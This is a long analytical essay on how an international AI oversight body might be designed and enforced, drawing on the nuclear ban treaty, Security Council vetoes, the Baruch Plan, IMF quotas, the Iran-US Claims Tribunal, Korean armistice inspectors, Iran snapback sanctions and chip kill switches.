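No great power has ever joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which since 2021 has forbidden its parties to develop, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty has 75 parties and 26 more signatories, together a majority of the world's states, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). But none of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the countries under American nuclear protection, including the NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and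 Australia, have also stayed out.

The nuclear ban treaty is healthy by the usual signs, but its membership makes consensus and compliance easier. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that calls nuclear deterrence a "fallacy". Governments adopted that declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026). The states that would object most strongly have stayed away, and no party had nuclear weapons when it joined. South Africa, whose ambassador presided over the conference, had dismantled its arsenal decades earlier.

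The treaty's members agreed to set up a system to help the victims of nuclear weapons and nuclear tests, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. None of the countries that carried out the tests has joined the treaty, so they have no duty under it to contribute.

Supporters hope the treaty will slowly make nuclear weapons disreputable, even in countries that rely on them. The treaty has broad backing. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of 45 states in Asia as parties, signatories or other supporters. So far the effect on arsenals is hard to see. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and the number is likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. But five years is a short time to change opinion on nuclear weapons, and nobody knows how large the arsenals would have been without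 the treaty.

A hundred states could sign an AI treaty of this kind without American or Chinese approval. If they promised not to host banned training runs, companies would have fewer places to build data centres. Such a treaty could last for decades because it would require nothing of the great powers, but for the same reason it wouldn't stop a training run in the United States.

### How often international organisations decline

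International organisations fail fairly often, whatever their relations with great powers. Of 561 that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015, after an average of 23 years. Successors replaced 28% of them, as the UN replaced the League of Nations. Members dissolved another 27%, and 22% lapsed through inactivity. Most of the rest merged with other organisations.

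Many of the deaths of international organisations came around the two world wars and the end of the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) identifies outside shocks as a leading cause. Organisations with worldwide membership survived better than regional ones. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely than average to die, while security organisations were the most likely, not counting those replaced by a successor. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) finds that major organisations die much less often than minor ones, though 21 have died since 1815. An AI oversight committee would be global and technical, which should help it last, but it would also deal with security.

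On these figures, an AI committee would probably survive its first ten years, because only 47 of the 561 organisations died that young. But an organisation can survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and counted one as alive only if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals. About 52% were alive, 10% were dead, and 38% were what she calls zombies, which keep an office and some activity but achieve little. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and didn't meet in full again until 2012.

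Gray finds that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff, which depends partly on whether people want to live where the headquarters is, and when those staff can make decisions without constant approval from governments. This explanation has little to do with great powers. In a later policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, because its general reputation can hide whether it is declining or only changing.

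Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas come closer to the question of power. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, and tested whether a member's withdrawal raised the risk of death in the following year. They controlled for each organisation's region, subject and size, and for the world wars. When a founding member left, the risk was about five times as high. They found no clear effect for withdrawals in general, but that estimate is compatible with anything from a 60% reduction in risk to a sixfold increase.

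The model's strangest result is that an economically powerful member's withdrawal seems to help an organisation survive. The coefficient is about −37, which would mean the withdrawal divides the risk of death by roughly 10 million billion. Coefficients this extreme usually appear when the event never happens in one of the groups being compared. Here, probably no organisation died in the year right after a powerful member announced its withdrawal. If so, the coefficient reflects too few cases rather than any benefit.

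Of 51 organisations that an economically powerful member left, 44 survived. But a state counted as powerful if it was in the top fifth by GDP or one of the three largest economies in the organisation, so many of these states were not great powers. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that none of the 12 organisations the United States left had died, yet elsewhere they discuss the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which collapsed within eight years.

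The tin council was a commodity organisation, the type of body most relevant to AI. Commodity organisations try to control the supply of a good, and they can't do that without its largest suppliers or buyers. The International Bauxite Association, whose members mined aluminium ore, lost Australia, which produced 30% of the world's supply. It then ran short of money and members and was gone by 1997. The United States has a larger share of AI compute than Australia had of bauxite. However, falling prices and a general turn towards free markets also hurt commodity organisations, so some might have failed even if every member had stayed.

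In a 2019 study of about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, the same two researchers found that states tended to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when others had left first. If a committee keeps ordering a great power to do things that power opposes, their preferences have clearly diverged. Among studies by other researchers, one found that organisations with more authority lose more members, and another found no relationship.

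None of this research records whether an organisation could enforce its decisions on a great power, so it can't show that a lack of leverage causes failure. It does show that international organisations often decline, and that many survive the loss of a powerful member. It provides very little evidence about whether states obey these organisations, because an organisation can keep functioning when a state disobeys it, as the ICJ did when the United States ignored its judgment.

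The two WTO cases against the United States are better evidence on whether great powers obey rulings. The court and the defendant were the same, but the European Union could threaten about a hundred times as much trade as Antigua and Barbuda, and only the European Union got the United States to comply. Domestic politics also differed, since the steel tariffs were raising costs for American manufacturers while the gambling restrictions had strong support at home. Two cases can't separate these causes, but they fit the view that a great power considers who backs a ruling. Neither the European Union nor Antigua needed a vote on the court to win its case.

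## How power-weighted bodies stall, exclude and fall out of date

Giving strong states seats on the committee and the decisive votes seems sensible if great powers obey rulings mainly when other strong states back them. The UN Security Council has the longest record of this arrangement, and its five permanent members use their vetoes even on decisions about their own conduct.

### Voting on one's own case

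On 25 February 2022, the day after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring it. In September it vetoed another, which condemned the referendums it had organised in occupied Ukrainian regions. Russia cast both vetoes despite the duty of Council members to abstain from votes on their own disputes. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, cites eight occasions between 1946 and 1951 when members honoured that duty, and 16 between 1952 and 1990 when they didn't. One of the few members to honour it later was Argentina, which sat out a 1960 vote on Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

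The rule that members must abstain from voting on their own disputes is still in force, but the permanent members share an interest in ignoring it. When Russia vetoed a draft on Crimea in 2014, the other four didn't mention the duty to abstain, perhaps because each might someday want to vote on a dispute of its own. At a debate in November 2025, nine states outside the Council called for members to follow the rule, and no Council member joined them.

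The rule also covers only votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes, not votes on coercive measures such as sanctions. An order to close a data centre is closer to coercion than to mediation, so a committee that copied the Charter would let the host state vote on the order. A stricter rule would need to define who is a party. The United States plainly has a stake in an American training run, but so does China, whose companies would gain from a halt.

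By April 2026 the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 156 vetoes, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Vetoes defeated 37 drafts and amendments between 2015 and 2024 (3.7 a year), up from 30 in the previous 25 years (1.2 a year).

These counts leave out drafts that their sponsors weakened or never put forward. In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, even though its supporters had repeatedly softened the text to persuade them to abstain (Lederer and Amiri, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, 2026). In September they blocked an American-backed plan to keep UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026). China's delegate blamed the impasse on the United States,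 which had left the 2015 nuclear deal and twice attacked Iran during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

A veto can also produce a result that the country casting it didn't want. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that backed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and would have closed the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. Russia wanted to extend the mission for a year, but its draft got only three votes, with eleven abstentions. The mandate was due to expire on 31 October, so the veto ended the mission six months earlier than the American draft would have. An AI inspectorate whose mandate needed regular renewal could also close if its members disagreed about terms, even if none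 of them wanted it to close that day.

Other states can sometimes work around a veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of each one, and the state that cast it is expected to explain itself in public. In November 2022 the Assembly also recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, set one up six months later. Willing governments could do that without Russia's help, but they couldn't inspect a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou without the cooperation of the United States or China.

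### What the veto bought

Defenders of the veto say that without it there would have been no Security Council. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, which wrote the UN Charter, US senator Tom Connally told delegates from smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft. *UN Security Council*, from the civil society alliance CIVICUS's Lens, accepts that the powers would not have taken part without the veto, but also calls it a "guarantee of impunity".

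The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Japan, Germany and Italy all left in the 1930s. The League's Council normally needed unanimity, which gave those three states something like a veto, but the League didn't count the votes of parties to a dispute, a rule that the Security Council neglects. In February 1933 the League's Assembly enforced this rule and adopted a report against Japan's occupation of Manchuria by 42 votes to 1. Japan announced its departure a month later. Its exit is less awkward for defenders of the veto than it first seems, because Japan couldn't block the report.

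No permanent member has left the UN. The Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council for about half a year in 1950, and in its absence the Council backed the defence of South Korea. The Soviet delegate came back in August and resumed using the veto. This record is decent evidence that the veto helps keep great powers in the UN, although they may also have stayed because the UN rarely asked much of them.

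The same bargain would achieve less for an AI committee. Much of the Security Council's work doesn't involve restraining its permanent members. Even during the Cold War, it imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia and an arms embargo on South Africa. Restraining the United States and China would be most of an AI committee's work, so if each could veto orders against itself, the committee would depend almost entirely on limits that both had accepted when they signed.

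### The Baruch Plan

A year after Connally's performance, his own government proposed a body without a veto. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, control the supply of uranium and thorium, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over its technical knowledge.

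Baruch thought the plan depended on punishment. The authority's plants would be spread around the world, and he warned that a state that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. He had built much of the plan on an earlier American report that deliberately avoided the subject of the veto.

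The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before any control treaty was signed, not after, and it refused to give up the veto. Andrei Gromyko, its delegate, told the Security Council in March 1947 that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the control body's majority. Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947) reports that he concluded his country could not hand such a body "the fate of its national economy", and that only the Security Council should punish violators.

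Gromyko had counted the votes correctly. The UN commission had approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). On a control body with the same members, the Soviet Union could expect to lose ten to two whenever a question divided East from West. The United States was giving up very little, because it could rely on friendly majorities throughout the UN in those years. It didn't cast its first Security Council veto until 1970.

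The United States had good reason to oppose a veto, which would let a cheat block its own punishment, and the Soviet Union had good reason to oppose a system without one, which would submit its industry to a majority led by its rival. This supports the claim that a great power won't join a body in which it expects to lose. It also shows why offering that power a veto may not help, because the United States would not have disarmed based on inspections whose findings Moscow could veto.

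The Baruch Plan would probably have failed whatever the voting rule. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. An American embassy analysis quoted by OSTI, the US energy department's archive, found no sign that the Soviet Union would abandon its "own gigantic atomic research project". Many Americans also had doubts about the plan, and the Carnegie Endowment notes a growing belief in Washington that the United States could and should keep its atomic monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another one or two decades to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

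Even so, the argument over the veto also harmed the talks. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to steer them towards technical questions, where agreement looked more likely, but an American memorandum set out the limits on the veto in more detail and made it the main dispute again. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier report, thought the promise of swift punishment added nothing, since only a war could punish a great power. His report had relied on warning instead. Only the authority would be allowed to run dangerous plants, so a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a clear sign of cheating, and governments could respond as they saw fit.

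Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about later technologies. They find that radical schemes of control can attract wide support that turns out to be tenuous or cynical. Support for an AI treaty could have the same weakness if its sponsors insisted on a voting rule that they knew a rival would reject.

### IMF votes and the size of economies

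The Security Council's veto arrangement is out of date. Any change to the UN Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members, so the list of states that hold a veto is still the one drawn up in 1945. The International Monetary Fund's quotas also lag many years behind changes in the world economy, even though they are based on statistics that can be updated.

| Country | Share of world output | Share of IMF quotas |
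|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 17.4% |
| China | 17% | 6.4% |
| Japan | 4% | 6.5% |
| India | 4% | 2.8% |
| Belgium | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Japan has a slightly larger IMF quota than China, although China's economy is more than four times as large. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because output makes up only half of the quota formula. But the full formula would still give China roughly 14% of quotas, more than twice its current share.

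The delay comes from the members who would lose by a revision. In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double total quotas and move about six percentage points of the total to fast-growing economies, which would lift China from sixth place to third. They intended the change to take effect by October 2012. Because the United States had a veto, the reform had to wait for Congress, which didn't approve it until December 2015. It took effect the next month, using economic data that ended in 2008. China's share of world output had since risen from 7% to almost 15%.

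Congress held up the reform even though it would have left the American veto intact. Many members disliked the IMF or wanted something from the White House in exchange. Another weakness of giving one state a veto is therefore that its domestic politics can hold up the whole organisation. In 2023 the IMF's governors avoided the argument by agreeing to raise every quota by 50%, which leaves each country's share unchanged.

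China built alternatives while it waited. In October 2013 President Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United Kingdom, Germany and France were among its 57 founding members, despite American objections. The bank opened in the same month the IMF reform took effect. China had also joined Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa in setting up the New Development Bank, where the five founders have equal votes.

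Congress was only part of the cause. The new banks pay for roads and power stations, so they compete with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank more than with the IMF. China also had a grievance at the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States each have nearly 13% of the votes and China has little more than 5%. It also had large reserves to lend and construction companies looking for work. China never left the older institutions, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has financed many projects jointly with the World Bank. At least in lending, a rival body can therefore complement existing institutions as well as threaten them.

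### Why some institutions adjust

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that a state unhappy with its share of the votes needs a good alternative to the institution to win a larger share, and that its alternatives depend on the kind of work the institution does. Where an institution becomes much more useful as more states join, or where a rival would be expensive to set up, unhappy members have few alternatives and the favoured members can ignore them. Where members can easily go elsewhere, the institution has to adjust or they will use it less.

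The IMF and the World Bank make a good test, because the same conference created them in 1944 with nearly the same members, shares and rules. The IMF rescues countries from financial crises, which works best with a worldwide pool of money, since neighbours often get into trouble together. The World Bank's development lending is easier to copy, and many governments and regional banks do it. Lipscy therefore expected the World Bank to adjust faster, and found that it had. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but reached second place in the IMF, tied with Germany, only in the early 1990s.

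It is harder to predict whether an AI committee would be rigid or adapt. A rival committee would be easy to announce, and China has already proposed its own organisation, but a rival couldn't offer the main benefit, inspection of the other great power's data centres. That suggests the committee would be rigid. However, a dissatisfied great power could leave and resume training without joining a rival. If leaving were attractive, Lipscy's argument implies that the committee would have to revise its voting weights quickly or collapse. Members who benefited from the old voting weights might not believe the threat to leave until it was too late.

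### How fast compute weights would age

Compute shares can move much faster than shares of world output. Over five years, an economy growing 8% a year gains about 27% on one growing 3%. In 2025, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues counted 75% of AI compute in the United States and 15% in China, and found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months. If China's compute doubled at that pace while everyone else's doubled once a year, China's compute would more than triple relative to America's in five years.

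Suppose votes follow the 2025 counts and a decision needs 80%. The United States and the other states together have 85%, so they can pass an order against China. After three years of growth at those rates, the shares of compute would be about 65% for the United States, 26% for China and 9% for the rest. If the weights were updated, the same coalition would have 74% and could not act without China. If they were not, the committee could still issue the order, but China would have a quarter of the world's compute and a good argument that the rules were out of date. A delay as long as that of the 2010 reform would make this mismatch worse.

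The growth rates are invented, and export controls or electricity shortages could push the shares the other way. Still, three years could be enough to change who has a veto. The treaty could require an automatic recount every year, so that no member could delay it. But frequent recounts give members more reason to build data centres to gain votes, while infrequent ones leave the weights out of date. A cap on total compute would ease both problems by slowing the growth, if the members could first agree on it.

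### States outside the room

Most countries have had no part in the main AI agreements made outside the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's AI Advisory Body, examined seven prominent initiatives, including the declarations from the AI summits in Britain and South Korea and the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, most of them in the global South, had joined none.

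But the count is a poor measure of power-weighting's effects. The seven countries that had joined every initiative were the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, while China had joined only two, so membership reflected alliances more than power. The count also excluded UN agreements open to every state, and it predates the Global Dialogue, which most countries attended.

Companies and campaigners often take part in such forums, but they can't make up for an absent government. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments still set the agenda, decide what the text says and choose how to carry it out. A country whose government is absent therefore has little say, even if many of its experts attend.

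Whether this weakens an agreement depends on what the absent states could do. The Advisory Body warned that partial rules invite a race to the bottom, with developers moving to wherever the rules are loosest. It also reported that none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country, a category that evidently leaves out China. A halt without the 118 absent states would therefore miss very little compute at first, but it would miss more as training became cheaper and companies looked for land and electricity in countries outside the agreement.

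Exclusion might also make people less willing to accept a committee's orders. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested this kind of effect with a survey experiment in four countries on different continents. They varied what people read about how an international body makes decisions and what it achieves, then measured whether people thought it legitimate. Both affected people's opinions, and democratic, expert and fair qualities of each mattered. The range of qualities that mattered was widest for economic bodies, narrower for security bodies and narrowest for climate bodies.

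The experiment suggests that a two-power council would need fair procedures as well as good results to win acceptance. A committee that prevented disasters would gain support, but it would lose some if people thought its procedures were unfair. However, the experiment doesn't show how much support a particular veto or voting weight would lose it, and AI oversight could resemble a security body, where fewer of the tested qualities affected support.

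*Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), a later study by the same three scholars and Soetkin Verhaegen, suggests that confidence in international organisations depends on more than procedure. They surveyed the public and people in leading positions in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States about six international organisations. Leaders had more confidence in those organisations than ordinary citizens did, and people who trusted their own country's institutions tended to trust international ones as well. An American who distrusts the US government may therefore distrust an AI committee too, however fairly it allocates seats.

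Neither study measured obedience. A president can defy a body that most voters respect if those voters care more about something else. Legitimacy probably matters more for the governments whose help a committee needs, such as those of countries that make chip equipment or host data centres. They would find it easier to join sanctions if their own citizens thought the committee's order was fair.

### Two powers and everyone else

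If the United States and China control a committee, they may use it to restrain others and excuse themselves. Suppose a joint project would be worth 30 to each of them but would carry a risk that costs the world 100, with 15 of that cost falling on each power and 70 on everyone else. Each power gains a net 15 and votes yes, while the world as a whole loses 40. Neither power has a reason to veto the project, and the countries that bear most of the cost have no veto.

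In 2002, the United States used its Security Council veto to obtain an exemption from the new International Criminal Court. It vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia to press other members to address its objection to the court. Less than two weeks later, the Council voted unanimously to give peacekeepers from countries outside the court a one-year exemption from prosecution there. It renewed the exemption once. In 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public, the United States couldn't find enough support for another renewal and dropped the request. Because renewal needed nine votes, the elected members could block it by withholding theirs. They would have had no such leverage over a permanent exemption.

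The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest large-scale case. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, forbids all other members from acquiring any, and asks the five only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India called this discriminatory, refused to join, and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. More than 50 years after the treaty took effect, all five still have nuclear weapons.

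Yet the treaty may well have made the excluded states safer. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries or more might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them in 2026. Some of the others would have abstained anyway, because of the expense or because an ally protected them, so the treaty doesn't account for the whole difference. But a treaty that also disarmed the two superpowers wasn't available in 1968, and the Baruch Plan had already shown that talks aimed at disarmament could fail.

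The same reply applies to AI. The United States and China hold most of the world's compute, so a bargain between them could remove much of the danger even if it were unfair. Without one, a country such as Kenya or Chile might face a race between the same two powers, with greater risk and no more influence. But the reply works only if the bargain limits the two powers themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly limited other countries, which made sense when the worry was that more states would get the bomb. In frontier AI, the states with the most compute are the main source of the risk, so a bargain that exempted them would leave most of that risk in place.

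Excluded states could still ask for something in return for their cooperation, such as a date on which the bargain expires unless they renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had such a clause, which required its members to decide in 1995, after 25 years, how long to extend the treaty. The nuclear powers lobbied for an indefinite extension and got one in exchange for promises that included progress on disarmament. The other members have had no comparable deadline to bargain with since.

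## How weaker states and neutral referees can bind stronger ones

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1995 deadline gave the weaker states bargaining power. In a few other cases, weak states or neutral judges have had leverage over stronger governments through arrangements the parties made before a dispute began.

### The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage, and the United States froze Iran's assets in American banks. Neither government trusted the other enough to move first. Algeria consulted each government and recorded the terms they would accept in two declarations, which both governments adopted on 19 January 1981. Iran would free the hostages, the United States would release the assets, and a new tribunal in The Hague would take over the claims that American companies had brought against Iran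 in American courts.

Even the exchange of hostages for money relied on a weak intermediary. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* required the money to be held at a central bank acceptable to both sides, in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank. The United States transferred about $8 billion on the day of the agreement, and Algeria ordered the money paid out once the hostages had left Iran. Algeria couldn't have forced either country to do anything. A stronger intermediary, such as the Soviet Union, would have had its own plans for Iran, and the Americans would not have trusted it with the money.

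The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has nine members. By its own account, each government appoints three, and those six choose three more from other countries. Most claims went to a chamber with one American, one Iranian and a chairman from a third country, and the tribunal assigned cases to chambers by lot. When the American and the Iranian disagreed, the chairman cast the deciding vote. The LessWrong critic of *AI 2040* doubted that Washington and Beijing would give outsiders this kind of tiebreaking vote.

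Iran and the United States could both accept the tribunal's third-country members because those members had no power over either government. The first three were two Swedes and a Frenchman, who served as individuals and could neither profit from a ruling nor enforce one. They were also physically vulnerable. In September 1984 two of the Iranian members attacked one of the Swedes, Nils Mangård, and the tribunal's work stopped for several months. A judge backed by a great power might have been safer, but the losing side would always have suspected that power of writing the ruling.

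A bank made sure that Iran paid, without the use of military force. In August 1981 the United States moved another $2 billion of Iranian money to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into a "Security Account" and passed the rest to Iran. When the tribunal ruled for an American claimant, the bank paid from the account without needing Iran's approval. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Claimants filed about 3,800 claims, and Iran told the tribunal in 2003 that all awards to private American claimants had been paid. Mark Feldman, a State Department lawyer who worked on the settlement, recalls in ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022) that it brought "billions in compensation for American investors, contractors and banks".

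A deposit raises p, the chance of punishment in the condition for obedience, almost to certainty because the state has already handed over the money, but only for penalties up to the size of the deposit. The Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) records that Iran topped up the account for years but stopped after large awards in November 1992 reduced it to $254 million. Iran argued that by 1999 only two private claims remained, together worth at most $62 million before interest, so the account already held more than enough. The judges still found Iran in breach and wrote that they expected it to comply.

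Iran still deposited nothing. In the tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges said they were "not empowered" to enforce their decisions and asked Iran to comply. They also refused an American proposal to suspend Iran's own claims until it did. The tribunal could therefore take money that Iran had already handed over, but had very little power to make it hand over more.

The deposit is also weaker evidence against power-weighting than it appears, because it bound Iran, the weaker country. Iran complained that the United States had deposited nothing, and that no state had ever had to give such a guarantee in international litigation. Iran agreed to the deposit only because the United States already held its money.

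The United States' response to losing is a better test. In May 1987 the tribunal ordered it to have the Federal Reserve Bank of New York return surplus Iranian funds, and it sent Iran about $450 million that month. The United States had no deposit to lose, but American companies still had many claims before the tribunal, and Iran could have stopped replenishing the account if Washington had refused to pay. The United States most likely obeyed because of V, the value of the cooperation that defiance would have ended, and this incentive didn't require the judges to have any power of their own.

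The deposit needed to deter a country from a frontier training run would be enormous. Suppose the run is worth $100 billion to the country, defiance would cost it $25 billion in lost cooperation and reputation, and it would have a 95% chance of forfeiting a deposit held by a neutral bank. The deposit would then have to be at least $79 billion to cancel the remaining $75 billion gain (75/0.95). China already has something like this deposit in American hands, because it held roughly $700 billion of US government bonds in late 2025 and Washington could freeze them. China holds no comparable amount of American money, so the United States would have to hand over a deposit voluntarily, which seems much less likely than Iran's agreement to leave behind a tenth of what it was getting back.

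### The neutral inspectors in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 also relied on neutral states, but it had no deposit or tiebreaker. As Jonsson (2006) describes in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, both sides promised not to reinforce their troops and to replace worn-out weapons only piece for piece, and a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check that they complied. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. To count as neutral, a country only had to have stayed out of the fighting in Korea.

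Inspection teams, with half their members from each pair of countries, watched five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. Mobile teams could inspect other places. The commission could only report what it found, and its reports went to another commission on which each side in the war had half the seats.

In the North, inspectors had to announce their checks two hours ahead and couldn't see original documents. They examined about four trains a week at one station, and the contents always matched North Korea's declarations exactly. In October 1953 the United Nations Command asked the inspectors to search an airfield near the Chinese border, where it believed North Korea had brought in crated fighter jets. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the trip. When the team arrived, it found no crates, the base commander refused to show his flight records, and the four countries couldn't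 agree on a report. The South imposed similar restrictions in 1954.

In June 1956, less than three years after inspections began, the United Nations Command expelled the inspectors from southern ports, and the commission then withdrew them from the North as well. A year later the Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons, after the US Secretary of State said that atomic warheads were coming to South Korea. The commission has not limited anybody's weapons since 1957, but Swedish and Swiss officers are still at Panmunjom, on the border, and Jonsson thinks the commission's presence has helped to keep the peace.

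The commission had other problems besides the lack of any penalty. Each side in Korea chose its own neutral members, instead of choosing them jointly as in The Hague, so the commission was guaranteed to tie whenever a vote mattered. It also had far too few inspectors. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, thought real control would take at least a hundred inspection sites on both sides, rather than five.

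The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues partly resembles the Korean design, since an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve a monitored training run. But a disagreement under the draft stops the run, whereas in Korea it stopped the inspection while the trains kept moving. An AI treaty could go further and treat any refusal to admit inspectors as a violation with the same penalty as a forbidden run, a penalty North Korea did not face for hiding a flight log.

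### Snapback

The World Trade Organization's court relied on a similar reversal, in which its rulings took effect unless every member rejected them. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) mentions that a few of the Security Council's sanctions committees have done the same with some decisions. The most ambitious example is "snapback", which diplomats wrote into the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.

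Under the agreement Iran limited its nuclear work and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. The United States wanted to be able to bring them back if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore turned the question round:

1. Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking it.
2. Within 30 days the Council had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one, the Council's president had to.
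3. If the resolution failed, for lack of votes or because of a veto, the old sanctions returned automatically.

A permanent member could thus use its veto to restore sanctions, and no permanent member could use one to prevent them.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, a few weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that keeping the sanctions lifted needed nine votes on 19 September and got only four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. Russia and China proposed a delay a week later and lost by the same margin, 4 to 9. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Germany had no seat on the Council that year, yet it could have started the process alone, and neither Russia nor China had a legal way to stop it.

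This is good evidence that great powers will sometimes give up a veto in advance. Russia and China voted for the mechanism in 2015, when they wanted the deal and didn't know whether anyone would use it. Getting the same consent in 2025 would have been very hard.

The results since then are less impressive. Russia and China consider the return of the sanctions illegal. Although the sanctions returned automatically, appointing the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor violations required consensus, and *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council never reached it. After Russian and Chinese vetoes ended the panel's mandate in September 2026, France asked how to enforce the sanctions without it. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions as one possibility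 a monitoring team of willing governments, like the one that replaced the UN's North Korea panel in 2024.

Snapback didn't bring Iran back into compliance either. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran responded by deciding to suspend an arrangement with UN inspectors. The sanctions were not Iran's only reason, since Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites that June.

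An earlier attempt shows how much snapback depends on other countries accepting its use. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 but tried to use snapback in 2020. Nearly all the other Council members replied that a country that had left was no longer a participant. Washington declared the sanctions restored, but almost every other country carried on as if they hadn't been. The rule was the same in 2025, but that time most of the Council thought the countries invoking it were entitled to do so.

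An AI treaty could apply snapback to chips. The parties would lift their export controls when the treaty began, and the controls would return after a complaint unless the members voted to keep trade open. A thirty-day wait would be too long, since a large site could finish a forbidden training run in that time. The parties would also have to decide who may complain. If any of five parties could restore the controls alone, and each had a 3% chance a year of doing so without good reason, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 78% (1 − 0.97^50). Requiring two parties to complain in the same year would cut that to about 8%, but a country that broke the treaty would then escape the controls if only one party complained.

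### Kill switches

All these devices rely on somebody to enforce the result. A shared kill switch, which Forethought proposes for its joint AGI project, would remove that need by letting outsiders turn off a data centre.

If the switch works by sending the chips a command to stop, the host government can cut the cable or post soldiers at the door. A safer design, used in one version of the threat in *AI 2040*, makes the chips stop unless they receive a new licence code every few weeks, so the host gains nothing by cutting the cable.

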